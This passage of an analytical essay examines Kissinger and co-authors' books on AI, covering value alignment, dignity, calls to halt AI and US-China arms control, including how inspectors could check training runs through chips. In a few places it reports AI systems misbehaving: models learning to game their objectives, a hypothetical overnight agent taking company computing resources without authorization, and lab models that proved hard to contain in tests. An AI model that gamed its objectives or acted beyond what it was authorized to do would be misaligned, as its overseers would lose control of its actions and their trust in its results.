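Schmidt's interests are a good reason to check what he says, and they may explain the choice of examples and the mildness of the remedies. Daniel S. Smith, in a blog post for The Times of Israel, also suspected that interests had influenced the optimism of *Genesis*. But a claim that suits Schmidt's interests can still be true. Whether great powers give up dangerous technologies is a historical question, and Kissinger and Allison, neither of whom had run a technology company, answered it more categorically than Schmidt had.

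Whittaker and Suchman's best evidence shows that people can refuse particular uses of AI, which *The Age of AI* accepts. It leaves open whether anyone can stop AI's development, since a city can ban facial recognition while research on it continues nearby.

### Changing people or changing machines

By 2024 Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt were also asking Rotenberg's question. In a passage of *Genesis* that Losey quotes, they write that one question must define human strategy: "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?"

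People could become more like machines through brain implants or genetic changes. Engineers are already working on brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between a brain and a device. A society might go further and breed a hereditary line of people designed to work with AI. According to The Washington Times (2024), which obtained an advance copy, the authors warn that this could split humanity into several lines, some vastly more powerful than others, and leave people physically and mentally dependent on a nonhuman intelligence. They call extreme redesign undesirable and probably unnecessary. Earlier in the article, the newspaper reported that people might need to consider engineering themselves to avoid being outclassed or wiped out, which makes the authors sound keener on the idea than they are.

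Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie prefer to make machines more like people, which requires teaching the machines human values. In 2019 Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher suggested simulations in which an AI could practise working out what is ethical or reasonable. *Genesis* proposes combining explicit rules with learning from experience, since an idea such as mercy may be impossible to write down as a rule. Its authors don't think good and evil are self-evident, and they don't want one culture to dictate morals to another, so machines would learn different rules in each country, and ideally for each user, within some baseline constraints.

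Almost everything depends on those baseline constraints. Without them, a machine in a police state would learn the values of the police. Somebody would have to set the constraints for the whole world, but Kissinger and his co-authors have already said that no culture should impose its morality on the rest.

Kissinger, Schmidt, Huttenlocher and Mundie also write that they would prefer that no AI smarter than humans emerge unless it is properly aligned, and that it would be unsafe to train an AI to understand people and then merely hope that it respects them. This condition is sensible, but it amounts to a conditional halt, which nobody can enforce if nobody can stop the development of AI.

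### A definition of dignity

*Genesis* proposes human dignity as one value that most cultures could accept. The part titled *Defining Humanity* starts from Immanuel Kant's view that people can reason morally and that nobody may use them merely as a means. It then defines dignity as a quality of creatures who are born vulnerable and mortal, and are therefore full of fear, but who can and do choose what they conceive as good over what they conceive as evil.

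They admit that this may exclude a person who is conscious but unable to respond, and suggest that dignity, once gained, might be permanent. That doesn't help a newborn baby, who has not yet gained it. The words "and do" are a bigger problem, because they seem to deny dignity to people who choose badly. The authors recommend dignity partly because it appears in international declarations, but the Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that all human beings are born equal in dignity. Kant also based dignity on the capacity for morality, which a criminal still has.

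Kissinger and his coauthors define dignity in a way that probably excludes AI, since an AI isn't born, doesn't die and feels no fear. They compare it to a literary character such as Hamlet, who seems human but has no sensations and can never make a new choice, because he is trapped in his play. The comparison works for feelings, if AI systems have none, but it fails for choices, because an AI agent that meets an unexpected obstacle does something no author wrote for it. Peter McCluskey, reviewing the book on his blog Bayesian Investor (2024), thought this passage combined confused morality with a poor understanding of where AI is going.

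Because the definition makes free choice part of being human, the authors say we may expect, or even demand, that people keep making conscious choices in the age of AI.

### Government and a life without necessary work

That demand is in tension with what they write about government. As Kirkus Reviews summarizes their view, a machine with potentially perfect knowledge might always make the right decision, yet citizens and leaders may not want to surrender their free will to it. On security, however, they are willing to give up a good deal of human control. In passages that Losey quotes, they expect several superior AIs to emerge, and think these could balance one another and keep the peace better than people can. They compare such an AI to the mediator in a bitter divorce, whose impartiality both sides can accept.

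A mediator is useful because neither side hired and trained her. But each of these AIs would belong to one of the countries involved and, under the authors' own proposal, would have learned that country's rules.

They are more relaxed about work. They believe AI could create enough wealth to free people from the need to earn a living, and they worry less about lost jobs than about people becoming passive consumers of what AI produces. They write that we already know how people live without having to work: "We call them the rich and the retired." They expect a painful transition, after which most people would work for pleasure and pride, provided society sets up systems for education and sharing the wealth.

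Rich and retired people mostly own assets or have a legal right to a pension, but someone whose labour nobody needs would depend on whoever controls the machines. Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt include total power for AI companies among their scenarios. Distribution is therefore most of the problem. *The Age of AI* was more cautious, warning that displaced workers would need new sources of fulfilment as well as income. Trevor Quirk reviewed *Genesis* for The Hedgehog Review in July 2025 under the related question of why relief from drudgery is not enough.

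### Losing control, and the calls to stop

Some readers of *Genesis* accepted that AI research would continue but doubted that the book offered an adequate response. One of them, the former American diplomat Mitchell Reiss, wrote in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI* (2025) that it was realistic to assume money, ego and power would keep research going. But he doubted the book's idea of an international body to license AI facilities. He asked whether it would share the benefits with governments that used AI to crush dissent, and how it would punish a member that broke the rules.

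McCluskey found the book so vague that he could not tell whether its authors considered human extinction worse than the end of democracy. He still thought it somewhat important. The book cites Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, two of the best-known writers on the danger of superintelligence, without criticizing them, and Kissinger's name might persuade political and military leaders to take that danger seriously. Kissinger himself had dismissed Yudkowsky's proposal weeks before he died.

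Schmidt (2025) sounded more worried a year later in *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, an essay for TIME. He described three developments that make AI harder to control when they come together. Models had learned to reason through problems in steps, and the same training could teach them to game their objectives. Agents could carry out plans on their own. Companies such as China's DeepSeek had released models that anyone could download and modify, which put those models beyond their makers' control.

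He imagined a business owner who leaves an agent running overnight to improve a supply chain. The agent works out that it needs more computing power, and by morning it has taken company resources without authorization. In 2021 Schmidt and his co-authors had reassured readers that an AI could not act outside the limits set by its code, just as AlphaZero could not move a pawn backwards. That is true of a chess program, but an agent with access to a company's computers can take far more actions, and its designers can't list them all in advance.

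Schmidt disclosed in the essay that he had invested in Anthropic, which had detected a cyberattack he described. He would lose money if governments stopped AI, but a company that markets itself on safety may also benefit when people worry about controlling AI. He did not call for a halt, and ended by writing that the choice "for now, remains ours".

Others have called for a halt. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law, and in November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. An American law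 would not bind Chinese laboratories, so the bill is open to the authors' objection that a halt would cede the future to those who keep developing AI.

That argument is harder to defend against doubts inside the laboratories. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

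A company that withholds a model can still train the next one, so withholding models does not yet amount to a halt. But Kissinger and his co-authors assumed that whoever continues developing AI will dominate the future, which is true only if the people who build the most powerful systems can control them. Nixon's officials gave up germ weapons partly because they doubted the weapons were reliable. A government that came to have the same doubt about its most advanced AI would have a reason to stop developing it even if its rivals continued.

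## Great-power dialogue and AI arms control

Kissinger and his co-authors did not expect any government to give up AI, so they looked for limits that rivals could accept while still building it. At the forum in November 2022, Kissinger called AI the new frontier of arms control and warned of "a mad race for some catastrophe", as Ignatius reported.

### The nuclear model

In arms control, rivals limit weapons and their use by explicit or tacit agreement. It grew out of deterrence, which prevents an attack by threatening harm greater than anything the attacker could gain. Kissinger and Allison recall that by 1962 American intelligence expected that even after a successful American first strike, Soviet retaliation would kill perhaps 62 million Americans. Neither side could win such a war, so each had a reason to help the other avoid starting one by mistake.

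The United States and the Soviet Union started with informal limits, such as agreeing not to interfere with each other's surveillance. Later they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 1972 they limited missile defences, because a country that fears it will soon be unable to retaliate may strike while it still can. Further treaties capped and then reduced their missiles. The two governments also worked together to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

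All this depended on each side being able to count the other's missiles, mostly from satellites, and coming to understand how the other thought about using them.

Arms control has a more mixed record than Kissinger and Allison suggest. The 1972 agreement on offensive missiles, which Kissinger negotiated, limited launchers because satellites could see them. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides fitted several, and their arsenals grew under the agreement. Kissinger later said he wished he had thought harder about multiple warheads. Several of the treaties the essay lists are also no longer in force. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002 and the one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and New START, the last limit on the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026.

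### Why AI fits the model badly

In The Atlantic in 2019, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher gave their first reason why AI arms control would be difficult. A missile deters only if the enemy knows about it, so a government loses little by admitting that it has one. But a tactic that an AI discovers in secret simulations works only while the enemy doesn't know about it, so disclosing it in negotiations would destroy the advantage. They feared that governments would therefore hide what they had, and that a rival facing weapons of unknown power might be tempted to attack first.

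This is their most original point about strategy, and it clearly applies to cyberweapons, which often stop working once the victim repairs the flaw they exploit. But the Cold War powers also had secrets of this kind, such as broken codes and methods for tracking submarines, and they signed treaties about missiles while keeping those secrets. Secrecy limits what a treaty can cover, but it doesn't make a treaty impossible.

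Kissinger and Allison added three differences in 2023:

1. Private companies lead the development of AI, and as they compete they will give too little weight to national interests.
2. Nuclear weapons are physical objects that inspectors can count, whereas AI is digital and its use is hard to observe.
3. AI advances too fast for long negotiations, so restraints have to come before countries build it into their defences.

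The political scientist James Johnson takes the first difference further. According to an article published by the Arms Control Association, he believes governments increasingly have to fear the actions of private firms as well as those of other states.

The third difference is awkward for Kissinger and Allison's own plan, which calls for a commission, then talks, then an international agency. The nuclear version of that sequence was slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened twelve years after Hiroshima, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took another eleven.

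### The proposals of 2021 and 2023

In *The Age of AI*, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote that major countries "should not wait for a crisis" before they start talking, a line that Gizmodo quotes. They set leaders several tasks, five of which appear in a review by Gardels, *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*:

1. Leaders of rival countries should be ready to speak to one another regularly.
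2. The leading AI and cyber powers should compare their military doctrines, so that each knows the other's motives and red lines.
3. Nuclear states should review their safeguards against accidental war, including protection for command and early-warning systems against cyberattack.
4. The major AI powers should use diplomacy and the threat of force to keep the technology from anyone seeking it for "unacceptably destructive purposes".
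5. Technologically advanced countries should agree on ways to gain time in a crisis, so that people make any decision that cannot be undone.

A government can carry out the third task without trusting any other government. The fifth task is the hardest. The authors accept that countries will have to automate their defences, since a defence that waits for a person to decide may be too slow to stop an automated attack. Both sides would be safer if both slowed down, but neither can easily see whether the other has.

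Kissinger and Allison proposed a sequence of steps in 2023, starting within the United States. Each company able to train large models would set up a group to study the human and geopolitical effects of its work. The president and Congress would appoint a nonpartisan commission to propose mandatory safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model.

Biden and Xi would then talk privately. Each would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from creating dangers abroad. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise them, on the model of Track II dialogue, in which informed private citizens from rival countries talk without officially representing their governments. After that, the countries with advanced AI would negotiate formally, aiming for a framework and an agency comparable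 to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The plan doesn't name any weapon or capability that the two countries should limit. Its best defence is Allison and Kissinger's observation that deadly rivals found "islands of shared interests" once they began to talk. Each superpower was in danger if terrorists stole a bomb from the other, so each had reason to explain how it guarded its own. The same reasoning applies to an AI model that could help someone make a virus, because China and the United States would each be in danger if a company in the other country lost control of such a model.

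### The fear of coming second

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to be safe make its rivals less safe, so all of them arm further. In *Genesis*, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt expect superintelligence to create an extreme version. Whoever first obtained a superintelligent AI might want above all to stop anyone else from getting one. Rivals would expect this and consider doing the same. Vandenbroeck reproduces the argument in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

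Sabotage would be one way to hold back a rival's AI development. Kissinger and his co-authors cite the precedent of Stuxnet, a computer worm uncovered in 2010 that reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges. An AI could disrupt a rival's research in ways its scientists could not trace, or flood the country with disinformation until the public turned against AI.

Governments would also find it hard to know who was ahead. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were building an atomic bomb because they had stopped publishing on fission. AI laboratories might also stop publishing, or publish false results to mislead competitors. The authors think leaders would then put speed and secrecy before safety, for fear that "there is no such thing as second place".

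But Mundie and his co-authors also say that a sudden breakthrough could reverse everyone's position and that an apparent lead may be illusory. If so, second place is less terrible than leaders fear, and the talks would be a useful place to persuade them of this.

Schmidt later treated sabotage as a possible source of stability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that saw a rival seeking dominance through AI would first spy on the rival's project and then covertly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the data centres with cyberweapons and finally with missiles. Because every state's project is vulnerable to such attacks, no state should expect its bid for dominance to succeed. The three wanted governments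 to make these steps of escalation clear to one another and to build data centres far from cities.

This faces a serious objection, most of which can be drawn from *Genesis*. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after a nuclear attack, which nobody can miss, whereas here a state would attack first, based on a guess about what a rival's computers are doing. If laboratories can hide in bunkers and publish false results, a state may strike a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. Schmidt and his co-authors could reply that the largest data centres are visible and that spies need only a rough idea of what goes on inside. That may be enough for covert sabotage, but it is a poor basis for firing missiles at another nuclear power.

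### What an inspector could count

Kissinger and Allison were right that nobody can count software, because anyone can copy it. Training the largest models, however, takes many thousands of specialized chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a small city. The United States already decides which of these chips China may buy. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and in November the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese use of chips in data centres abroad.

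Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors could use the chips to check how a model was trained. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. The company would keep a record of the whole training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would then examine a sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to check that the recorded run produced those fingerprints.

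They would not need to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors pick n chips at random, then

chance of missing the run = (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the chips are involved and 100 are inspected, the chance that inspectors find none of those involved is about 0.6 percent. The calculation assumes that inspectors know about all the chips, which will become harder to ensure in China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were building up their own supply, although he thought they were many years behind.

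Counting chips also has the same problem as counting missile launchers did in 1972, because better methods get more out of each chip, much as extra warheads got more out of each missile. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a fixed limit would permit a model that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more ordinary businesses.

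Military use of AI is much harder to inspect than training. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) concludes that countries are unlikely to agree on limits to AI in nuclear systems, because checking compliance would be very difficult even with highly intrusive inspections. A government can change the software on a military computer as soon as the inspectors leave, and no nuclear power is likely to let them into its command centre.

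The International Atomic Energy Agency is also an odd model for restraining the United States and China. It mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not make them, and it does not inspect the American or Chinese arsenals. An AI agency built the same way would mostly monitor countries other than those two.

### Two powers and many users

Kissinger and Allison saw a "narrow window" for agreement because only the United States and China could train the most sophisticated models. This is still broadly true, but the downloadable Chinese models that worried Schmidt let many more people use advanced AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

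Nobody can recall an AI model once people have copied it, so Washington and Beijing would have to agree on what companies may release. Their interests differ more on this than those of the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Both superpowers wanted few nuclear states, whereas China gains customers and goodwill by giving its models away. It has a strong reason to withhold only models dangerous enough to threaten China itself. An agreement on those models would be worth having, but it would not limit most of the spread of AI.

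### What the two governments have agreed

In an October 2023 essay, Kissinger and Allison recommended that Biden and Xi discuss AI at their meeting near San Francisco the next month. The two presidents did meet there and agreed to open government talks on AI, but officials were already preparing the meeting when the essay appeared, and no public evidence shows that it put AI on the agenda. Delegations from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

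Trade became the main topic after Donald Trump returned to office, and tariffs and rare earths dominated his meeting with Xi in South Korea in October 2025. Mundie was promoting his own proposal that the United States and China require AI systems to contain a "trust adjudicator", a built-in component that checks each intended action against laws and shared moral norms. The columnist Thomas Friedman described it in The New York Times in September 2025. Countries could test imported products for the component, so the requirement would be easier to enforce than a limit on secret research. But a military that builds its own systems could leave it out, and somebody would still have to choose the norms.

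AI returned to the agenda in 2026. Talks on AI at the Beijing summit in May ended with nothing signed, as Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. American and Chinese trade negotiators discussed AI in September, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Days later Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

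*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' announcements. The Chinese text uses "AI" where the American text uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

Before the next summit, Bessent said the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

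Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the US and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two countries' disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

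The next day Bessent said on CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons. But in the same interview Bessent described the agreement first as covering "any military decisions" and then only "major" operations, a difference that matters for drone design.

Leaders have begun the regular talks that *The Age of AI* sets as the first task. Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Supporters can point out that the Cold War powers also began with communication, setting up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they limited any missiles. Analysts cited by CBS News made a similar case for the September summit, which produced no major breakthrough but created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

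Sceptics have a good answer, at least about the pledge on human control, which may have been easy to make because it forbids something neither leader wanted to do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that militaries are not adopting AI for nuclear decisions. In China, only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, has the authority to launch, and he is unlikely to want to share it with a machine.

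The greater danger is that a person makes the decision with information an AI has selected. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that American, Chinese and Russian forces are racing to build AI into their command systems, and that commanders under pressure may receive menus of options generated by algorithms. A president with a few minutes to choose from such a menu would satisfy the pledge but have little chance of finding out what the program had left out. The proposal in *The Age of AI* to gain time is aimed at this problem, but Bessent mentioned no minimum time for decisions when he described what Trump and Xi had agreed.
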